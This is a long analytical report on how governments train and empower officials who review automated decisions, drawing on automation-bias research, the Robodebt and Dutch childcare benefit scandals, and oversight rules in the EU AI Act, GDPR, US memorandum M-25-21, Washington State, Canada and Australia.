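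Reversals on appeal are even easier to misread. Of the 900 people whom reviewer A penalised, 40 (4.4 per cent) did nothing wrong. If 25 people appeal and 15 win, a critic could say that 60 per cent of the penalties were wrong, and the agency could say that fewer than 2 per cent were. Nobody could work out the true rate from the appeals.

### Disputed answers

The cleaner's flag has a right answer, which her payslip settles, but other flags depend on judgement. One official may think a confusing phone call gave a claimant a good reason for not declaring a shift, while another, equally careful, thinks the claimant should have asked again. If the agency marks the second official wrong, it is testing whether she agrees with whoever wrote the answer.

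An agency can find out how often experienced officials disagree by asking several of them to decide the same cases separately. If they agree on only 80 per cent of the cases, a reviewer who disagrees with one of them on 20 per cent may be just as competent as that official. Cases on which the officials disagree should not count towards any reviewer's catch rate.

When a case could reasonably be decided either way, the agency can still assess whether the reviewer did the work. It can check whether she opened the phone log, considered the claimant's explanation and applied the correct legal test, and accept either result if she did. If the agency left these cases out of the assessment, reviewers would learn that it cares about duplicate payments and not about whether they listened to the claimant.

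## When is a trained overseer not enough?

A reviewer who scores well on seeded flags can catch errors when she has the whole file and enough time to read it. She may still confirm the cleaner's penalty if her manager expects twenty decisions an hour, or if only a supervisor can cancel a flag. Some critics think better working conditions would not solve the problem either, and that governments should stop treating reviewers as the main protection against bad systems.

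Green (2022) makes this argument at length in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world that discuss human oversight of government algorithms. Almost none cited evidence that officials could carry out the oversight expected of them, and those that mentioned evidence usually expressed doubts.

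### What policies ask of overseers

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict "solely" automated decisions. An agency can avoid these restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Another fourteen, including all ten on American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, stress that officials are free to depart from the system's output. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that an overseer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant evidence.

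Green argues that research gives little support to any of this. People who are free to disagree with predictions often ignore accurate ones and follow inaccurate ones. Explanations of an output have led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and one study found that showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to the risk of reoffending after seeing a risk score, apparently without realising it. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

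He traces part of the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its bad predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that these policies make poor systems look acceptable. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court let judges consider COMPAS scores provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld his sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some decisions, so it has to be good enough to do that. Austria's employment service likewise played down its algorithm's role when criticized, calling it only a "second opinion" after praising it as objective and precise.

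The policies also affect who gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have prevented this arrest by being more careful, but she had not chosen the system and could not have withdrawn it.

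### How well the argument holds up

The usual reply is that agencies can make oversight work by training overseers, giving them authority and designing systems better. Kahn and colleagues agree, and want agencies to address the users, the technology and the organisation together. Green does not dismiss this view. He considers the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and expects research to improve it somewhat.

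Some of that improvement is already visible. Brief training helped in the flight simulator, and Green mentions Allegheny County's call workers, who could check the original records, as an exception. Many of the experiments he relies on gave people no information beyond what the algorithm had, which makes it much harder to beat. The official with the cleaner's payslip doesn't need to be better than the system at prediction, because she can read a line that wasn't in the system's data.

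More recent evidence partly supports him. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy in decision tasks. Combinations also did worse when the AI was better than the people and improved when the AI was not better, so buying a more accurate system might make a human check less useful.

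However, a person and a system working together could do worse than the better of the two alone and still beat the officials who made the decisions before. The average also covers many arrangements that nobody would recommend to a benefits office. It is good evidence against assuming that adding a person helps, but it doesn't rule out that a trained person with access to a payslip could help.

Green also argues, independently of these studies, that even perfect overseers could not make an unjust system just, and that by making it more accurate they would make it harder to oppose. This is persuasive for a system that no government should run, but less so for an ordinary benefits system, where overseers who catch 80 errors a month spare 80 people a penalty, and it would be odd to hold that against them.

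Green's more useful advice is that an agency should repair a system that needs many overrides, or stop using it. He is responding to guidance that treats an official who rarely disagrees with a system as a rubber stamp. Suppose 40 of the benefits agency's 100 wrong flags each month involve late wages. The agency could train every reviewer to find them, or it could make the rule check the previous month's declaration before it raises a flag. Changing the rule would also protect people whose reviewer is tired.

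### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is appropriate for those decisions and that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency produced evidence that it works.

He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed open and rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with tougher tests when mistakes would do more harm.

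| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

Deciding the cleaner's penalty involves comparing two pay totals, which requires no discretion, and judging whether she was at fault, which requires a good deal. The agency would do best to automate the comparison, once it has repaired the rule, and leave the question of fault to an official.

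If people and the algorithm are to work together, developers would first test the combination with members of the public, because these experiments are quick and harmless. They would then test it with practitioners in a laboratory. Only a good result would justify using the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it because people's use of algorithms can change over time.

The public, or a body answerable to it, would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases his proposal for cities on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department there that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on how it would use and govern the technology, and the city council decides after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final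 version responds to them.

The Arkansas health agency, which never told legislators about its algorithm, would have found this hard. But institutional oversight still requires expertise, because somebody has to design the tests and the councillors have to recognise a bad one. A laboratory test also can't show how officials will treat the hundredth flag of the week two years later, so the agency would still need seeded cases after launch.

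Officials would still have a role, since people take part in the decision in at least three of the four boxes. Green's proposal requires an agency to prove that both the system and the training are effective.

### Why the official is there

The Detroit detective became what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

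One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. They did make a serious mistake, but the designers had given them a light that didn't show whether the valve was actually closed.

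Outsiders may blame an overseer who signed off on a bad decision, even when relying on the system was sensible. They also tend to overestimate how much a person contributes when she works with a very capable system. If the benefits agency wrongly penalizes the school cook because the official's screen hid the phone log, the record will show only that an official confirmed the penalty.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think that legislators often require a human in the loop without deciding what purpose that person serves. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they warn against assuming that a person and a machine will simply combine their strengths. They list several purposes the person might serve.

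| Purpose | What it might mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Correction | The official cancels wrong or biased flags |
| Resilience | She stops the system, or takes over by hand, when it breaks down |
| Justification | She gives reasons for the penalty |
| Dignity | She listens to the claimant and treats him as a person |
| Accountability | She answers for the decision |
| Friction | She slows the process down so that problems can come to light |

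They also describe people who stand in for human values, help the public use a system, or are kept mainly to preserve their jobs.

Overseers with different purposes need different arrangements. An official who is meant to slow decisions down can't do so if her manager rewards speed. One who is meant to take over in an emergency needs regular practice at doing the whole job. If an agency offers its overseers no training, there is good reason to suspect that they are there to take the blame, since that role requires none.

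The distinction also limits Green's conclusion, because most of his evidence concerns correction. A hearing officer who is no more accurate than the software may still be worth having if claimants want a person to hear their explanation. But the agency can't cite her involvement as proof that its penalties are correct.

### Answering for decisions in advance

Blaming an official after something goes wrong is different from telling her beforehand that she will have to explain her work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this kind of advance warning in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did the simulated flying task, and only some of them expected to have to justify their performance afterwards.

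Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Training, by contrast, had no significant effect on omissions. Accountability likely reduced them because expecting to explain oneself affects the whole session, not just the moments when the aid gives an instruction. Holding students accountable for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not have the same effect.

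The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and told some of them that they were accountable, which made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students and pilots. Perhaps pilots feel responsible for an aircraft anyway, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not help.

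A later experiment gave 52 students an unreliable aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent. That difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The experiment was small, but it suggests that accountability helps most when the automation is poor.

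Many psychologists favor holding people accountable for how they reach a decision, not just for how it turns out, because fear of a bad result can make people defensive. The benefits agency could ask each reviewer to explain five randomly chosen decisions a month, including some cancellations. If ten reviewers spent ten minutes on each explanation, this would take a little over eight hours a month in total. But it would be unfair to demand explanations from reviewers who had no chance to do the work properly.

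### What keeps officials from using what they know

The simplest obstacle is a lack of time. Suppose a proper check of a flag takes ten minutes. A reviewer with 100 flags a month needs about 17 hours, which she can probably find. If the agency then lowers its threshold and the number of flags triples, she will need 50 hours unless it hires more reviewers. If she still has only 17, she gets about three minutes and twenty seconds per flag. She can't do the full check she was trained to do, and will have to choose between checking the payslip and checking the phone log.

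Managers may not be able to count on the system to free up time for checking. In Skitka's first simulator experiment, students with the automated aid found the work just as difficult as students without it, said they had tried just as hard, and steered no more accurately.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) make staff time one of their main demands. The report comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people fighting technology-driven cuts to benefits. De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas. He and Quay-de la Vallee want staff numbers to rise with the number of automated decisions, and warn that paying for this will probably use up some of the savings an agency hoped for. An agency that can't afford it should be very cautious about buying the system.

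Performance targets can do as much harm as a heavy caseload. If confirming a flag takes one click and cancelling it means filling out a form, a reviewer judged on cases closed has a reason to confirm, even if no manager tells her to. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore advise agencies not to reward speed.

An official may also lack the formal authority to act, as the Arkansas nurses did, or be afraid to use it. Poland's employment advisers could override the algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. It pointed to lack of time and fear of their supervisors' reaction. Those are poor reasons to leave a category unchanged, even if most of the categories were right.

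Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say agencies should write down exactly how much authority an official has to change a decision. People should know whether the official handling their case can replace the decision entirely or only adjust it by a few hours of care.

A reviewer may have the time and authority but no way to find out why the system raised a flag. An added explanation might only make a wrong flag more convincing, so seeing the original entries would usually help her more. The school cook's reviewer could learn far more from seeing two payments of £250 under different codes than from the message "income discrepancy contributed strongly to this score".

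Overseers' skills also fade. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people who supervise an automated process rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves, and that the next generation may never learn them. Yet supervisors have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced and had used the AI for only a few months. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. Still, agencies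 should not assume that twenty years of practice will protect a skill that officials have stopped using.

### Robodebt

The July 2023 report of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes a department that stopped using expertise it already had. Compliance officers had long treated a mismatch between the income a person declared and their tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department left welfare recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't, it averaged their annual income.

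Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, at $500 each. The system therefore treats her as having failed to declare $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, or $6,500 in total.

Officials saw the problem without needing great technical knowledge. In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not fit the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 gave ministers the impression that no new legislation was necessary. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the scheme was demanding money people did not owe, and in 2017 she took her concerns to the head of her department. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averages alone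 could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it in draft.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at more than $1.7 billion, claimed from over 400,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

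Robodebt had the expertise it needed, but the department removed the officers' investigations from the process, and senior people ignored the lawyers, the tribunal and their own staff. A course on automation bias would hardly have helped Taylor, who had already noticed the error. She needed the attention of someone with the power to stop the scheme.

Consistent with that diagnosis, the commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, a clear way for people to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making. This is similar to Green's institutional oversight, though an auditor can also examine systems already in use.

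### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's risk model selected childcare benefit claims for closer review, but the harshest part of the process was a legal rule that officials applied afterwards. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the December 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, describes how the authority reclaimed the entire benefit from parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid €500 of her share might have to repay all €10,000.

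An official who knew the rule very well would have applied it more consistently, and so done more harm. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, supported the strict interpretation until October 2019. The committee blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts, and found that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

Some people inside and outside the authority saw the injustice much earlier. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in its benefits department, wrote a memo about a group of parents whose payments it had stopped while investigating a childminding agency. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman published a report covering some 230 families and also called for compensation. The authority did not follow Palmen's advice, and her memo became public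 only in 2020.

The officials who checked the claims also received no information about why the model had given someone a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They could not have known that nationality had contributed to a particular family's selection, so they might easily have taken the selection itself as a sign that something was wrong with the claim.

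Front-line staff therefore didn't know how the system worked, while the authority's leaders ignored the legal expertise they had. Training could have helped reviewers understand the system if the authority had been willing to explain the model to them, but it could not have changed the all-or-nothing rule. To get the rule changed, officials would have needed a way to report that it was producing cruel results, and a senior person with a duty to reply.

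### Shared centres of expertise

Most agencies can't employ their own specialists in statistics, interface design and the psychology of automation. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore proposed shared centres of expertise to help agencies choose and design systems. They modelled these on two American bodies founded in 2014, the US Digital Service and 18F. The US Digital Service grew out of the effort to fix HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, after its failed launch. 18F was part of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, and other agencies paid for its help.

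A team like that could have asked the benefits agency why its rule used the date of payment, then watched reviewers use the screen before anybody signed a contract. It could also have shared what it learned at one agency with others. A fault in payroll data will affect both housing and unemployment benefits, but the two offices may never talk to each other.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his cost-cutting programme. In February the administration dismissed dozens of its original staff, and 21 others resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. The General Services Administration closed 18F on 1 March.

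These events show how quickly a government can lose a shared centre, not that such centres fail to improve systems. Neither body had much protection from a president who wanted something else from it, and most of what the staff knew about particular systems left with them. A centre with its own statute and budget would be harder to close. Agencies would also be wise to keep at least one person who understands each important system, so that they don't depend entirely on a shared team.

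### Systems that staff can correct

Mulligan and Bamberger also want agencies to buy contestable systems, which let the people who use them question and adjust how they work. In a contestable version of the benefits system, the reviewer would open the cook's record, see the two entries of £250 and mark one as a duplicate. The system would recalculate his earnings and withdraw the flag. Her correction would go to the person who configures the rule, who could look for the same pattern in other claims and hold back any penalties on those claims.

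Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban likewise want agencies to fix recurring faults at their source. If an algorithm regularly allocates too little care to people with cerebral palsy, someone with more authority than front-line staff should fix it, so that staff don't have to correct each case.

Officials can misuse the power to adjust a system, as probation officers did when they manipulated risk scores. The agency needs to log each change and the reason for it, and should check whether the changes benefit some groups more than others. It should probably require a second person to approve changes to the rule itself, but let a reviewer correct an obvious duplicate alone.

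Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also propose letting managers see patterns across cases, so that they notice if the system suddenly sends out many similar notices. If staff abruptly stop overruling the system, senior officials should find out why. The system may have improved, or a new target may leave staff no time to disagree.

The report also recommends involving benefit claimants from the first discussion of whether to use AI, through a body that can at least demand information from the agency and its contractors. A claimant is better placed than any official to notice that a record belongs to somebody else. Agencies would pay claimants for this work without counting the money against their benefits. Otherwise, an agency could later flag the payment as undeclared income.

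The proposals were developed after a workshop with officials, lawyers, technical experts and people on benefits, and were not tested as a package. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows what training overseers need, or which form of oversight suits benefits work. It also claims that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but it cites Green for this, and he argues nearly the opposite.

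Some of their ideas would be useful even if he is right. They want every agency to be able to return quickly to a process without AI when a system fails, which is possible only if enough staff can still do the work by hand. They also suggest that when an agency can't review decisions in time, it should consider presuming in the applicant's favour. At the benefits agency, a flag could lapse if no official has checked it within a month. Some people who hid wages would escape a penalty, and managers would have a strong reason to hire enough reviewers.

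## What training do governments require, and what do they provide?

The benefits agency may have a legal duty to train its reviewers, depending on where it is and how its software works. A coded rule flagged the cleaner, and two of the best-known sets of rules on human oversight don't cover systems that only apply coded rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes software that carries out rules defined solely by people, and the policy for US federal agencies has a similar exclusion. Both would cover the learned score that labelled the school cook "high risk". Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic, so probably neither would have required training for the officials who handled its debts.

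European data protection law and Canada's directive on automated decisions are broader, because they apply to coded rules as well as learned models.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who can have benefits. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system. The provider must build it so that an overseer can:

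- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it.

A page in the provider's manual would be a weak safeguard if used to meet the second requirement, because even the simulator crews who heard an explanation of automation bias followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

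Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The benefits agency would have to assign oversight of the risk score to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The article lists competence separately from training, so an agency whose staff have taken a course but still misread the score has arguably broken the rule. But the article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how to test for it. Punzi and colleagues similarly complain that the Act's duties on providers are detailed but come with little practical guidance.

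The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually without their taking part. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In one test, Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photographs. If two checkers each confirmed false matches at that rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm about 2 per cent of false matches (0.14 × 0.14). In practice their mistakes will overlap more, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both.

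EU or national lawmakers can also drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because officials are most likely to use the technology in those fields.

### What the Omnibus changed

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most public-sector systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The wording of the two articles stayed the same.

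Agencies with older systems have even more time to comply. If the benefits agency starts using its risk score in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, the agency has until 2 August 2030. Starting in November rather than December could therefore delay its duty to train reviewers by more than two and a half years.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and since February 2025 has applied to nearly every organisation that uses AI. The original article required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An agency can probably now comply by offering a sensible course, even if some of its staff learn nothing from it.

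Lawmakers made this change partly because the old duty was a burden on small firms. That is a fair reason to relax the duty for a bakery that uses a chatbot, but a weak one for a government department that issues penalties. The department would still have to meet Article 26 once it applies. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only training duty the Act imposes on it. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now cover Article 26. Those guidelines could settle what "necessary competence" means.

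A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency in some countries may face no fine.

### A competent reviewer in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it reviews it. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data. If the person affected contests the decision, the reviewer must also assess any new information that person provides.

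This standard concerns what the reviewer does in a particular case. An official who never opens the cleaner's payslip would fail it even with a certificate in AI literacy, and one who reads the whole file might pass without having attended a course. The standard is therefore better than a training rule for catching officials who approve a system's output without checking it. But regulators usually examine a decision only after somebody complains, and they can learn little from a single file about how the official handles the other 99 flags she gets that month.

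Britain has put the same idea into statute by requiring a test of "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's guidance on AI advises organisations to teach reviewers about a system's limitations and how often it could be wrong. If the benefits agency's reviewers are too poorly trained to meet the test, the agency owes every affected claimant the safeguards for solely automated decisions. It may not have offered those safeguards because it believed its reviewers were enough. The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher, but since 2022 it has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies.

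British government departments also have to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions about the public. The standard form for these records has an entry for the training that staff must complete. A claimant's lawyer could use this entry to find out whether the reviewers had any training. But departments were slow to start, and had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to a House of Commons Public Accounts Committee report that March.

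None of these legal texts gives a syllabus. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, sets out the minimum that operators should learn, though it disclaims any legal interpretation. They should know how the system works, what to do with its output and how to take back control. They should also see examples of its failures and learn how to respond to the most common ones.

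The supervisor also says that operators may need to know which kind of mistake does more harm, such as when a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, and that they need criteria for judging decisions that have no clear right answer. To apply these points, the benefits agency would tell reviewers how much worse a wrong penalty is than a missed one and explain what counts as a good reason for not declaring wages.

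### The American federal memorandum

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum's training rule applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to government services.

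Agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate such AI, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. OMB says this training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on artificial intelligence would not be enough. This requirement is more useful to an overseer than anything in the AI Act, because it helps her learn about the faults she is likely to meet.

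The memo is also unusual in requiring assessment, but it lets the agency decide what counts as assessment. Either a ten-question quiz or a year of seeded cases would arguably meet the requirement.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memo from March 2024 with a very similar training rule. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The earlier rule required agencies to combat problems in how people and machines work together, and named automation bias as an example. The current rule leaves that out, so an agency could now train its operators thoroughly on a system without mentioning automation bias.

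OMB has issued further guidance since then but has not replaced the training rule. In a December 2025 memo on ideological bias in language models, it told agencies to review their contracts for those models (GovExec, 2025).

An agency that does not follow the required practices for a high-impact system must stop using it. This is a stronger sanction than a fine, which would only move money between public accounts. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Limited pilot programmes and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on it directly to challenge a penalty confirmed by an untrained official.

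### Compliance after April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, and moved four others out of use or back to an earlier stage. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an update.

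Homeland Security's silence matters because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The public had no up-to-date official account of whether the agents had learned how often the app picks the wrong person.

NASA's case shows why an agency's own assurance is weak evidence. The agency told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and an independent review as not yet complete. The published inventory entries also cover several practices besides training, and they don't show how many operators took a course or what they could do afterwards.

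Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their uses of AI. The Department of Energy, for example, reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, so the memo no longer required it to train their operators. The decision may well have been right, since much of what people do with an office assistant doesn't affect anyone's rights.

According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies classed 12 per cent of their AI uses as high-impact, compared with about 16 per cent in the equivalent categories a year earlier. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses (GovExec, 2026). Agencies also listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the memo but that they had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, found that many agencies justified this by saying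 that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

This test could remove the training duty where overseers most need training. The benefits agency could argue that its risk score is not the principal basis for a penalty because an official makes the final decision. If OMB accepted the argument, the agency would not have to train that official, even though it was relying on her judgement to call the system low-risk. To prevent this, the memo states that a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, suggested to FedScoop that a simpler question is whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

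### Washington State and New York

Washington State's facial recognition law, which has applied to state and local agencies since July 2021, has a training rule that a manager could easily follow. Agencies must periodically train everyone who operates a facial recognition service or handles personal data obtained from it. The training must cover what the service can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output, and, where relevant, the duty to review important decisions.

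If a match could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the statute requires the agency to ensure meaningful human review by a person who has had that training and has authority to change the decision. An officer with the required training and authority qualifies even if she is bad at matching faces. The statute requires agencies to test the service under operational conditions, but it does not require a similar test of the reviewers.

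A New York bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 covered automated decisions by state agencies generally. It defined meaningful human review as review by people who understood a system's risks and limitations, were trained to use it and could change its decisions. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the law, which now focuses mainly on an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of automated tools used in employment decisions and protection for state workers' jobs. The inventory helps outsiders find out that a system exists but doesn't help officials check its output.

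### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases training requirements on how much harm a federal system could do. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that rates the system's impact at one of four levels, from little or none to very high and irreversible.

The directive requires no training at level I. At level II, the department must have documentation on how the system works. At level III, staff must complete training courses. At level IV, they must do so repeatedly, and the department must have a way to verify that they have. At levels III and IV, people must also make the final decision.

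Spending more on training where mistakes do more damage makes sense, but it gives the questionnaire a lot of influence over how much training reviewers get. The benefits agency's penalties are for a few hundred pounds and can be refunded, so its system might be rated level II, meaning moderate impact. Its reviewers could then start work with documentation and no course. But a wrong penalty could cause a cleaner to miss a month's rent, and the cleaner might consider that a serious impact.

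Even at level IV, the department only has to verify that staff finished the training. It would meet that requirement even if a reviewer completed every course and still confirmed every wrong flag. If a department breaches the directive, the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that manages the public service) decides which internal measures are appropriate.

Australia relies more on policy than on statute. Version 2 of the government's policy on responsible use of AI took effect in December 2025 and requires agencies to give all their staff general training, which the first version had only strongly recommended. A change to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will make organisations disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they automate and what personal information they use. This should help people learn that a computer was involved in a decision, but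 it does not require organisations to train the people who check automated decisions.

### What each rule asks for

The table leaves out New York, whose amended law is mainly about disclosure.

| Rule | Who must be trained | In what | How competence is checked | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Overseers of high-risk systems | Not specified | No method set | A fine, if the country allows fines for public bodies |
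| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI | AI literacy suited to their role | No required level | Penalties that each country sets |
| EU and UK data protection law | No express duty, but the reviewer must be competent | Not specified | By a regulator or court, usually after a complaint | The decision may count as solely automated; a reprimand or fine is possible |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | The particular system and its risks | An assessment that the agency designs | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
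| Washington State | Operators of facial recognition and staff who handle its data | Its limits, its output and the duty to review | No individual test | An untrained person's review does not count; no fine specified |
| Canada, level III | Staff who review, explain or oversee the system | How the system works | Course completion | Internal government measures |
| Canada, level IV | The same staff, repeatedly | How the system works | Verified course completion | Internal government measures |
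| Australian AI policy | All staff | Responsible use of AI | Left to the agency | No legal penalty |

Suppose Reviewer B, who cancelled flags at random and caught only one wrong flag in ten, has attended every course. She satisfies the training rules in Washington and Canada, which require attendance, and Article 4, which requires only an effort from her employer. Data protection law would not treat her involvement as meaningful if somebody discovered that she never opened the files. Article 26 requires competence that she plainly lacks, but it does not require her agency to test her, so the agency might not find out.

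M-25-21 would be the most likely to expose her, but only if her agency chose a demanding assessment. She might get full marks on a quiz about how the system works. None of the rules requires an agency to know how many wrong outputs its overseers catch.

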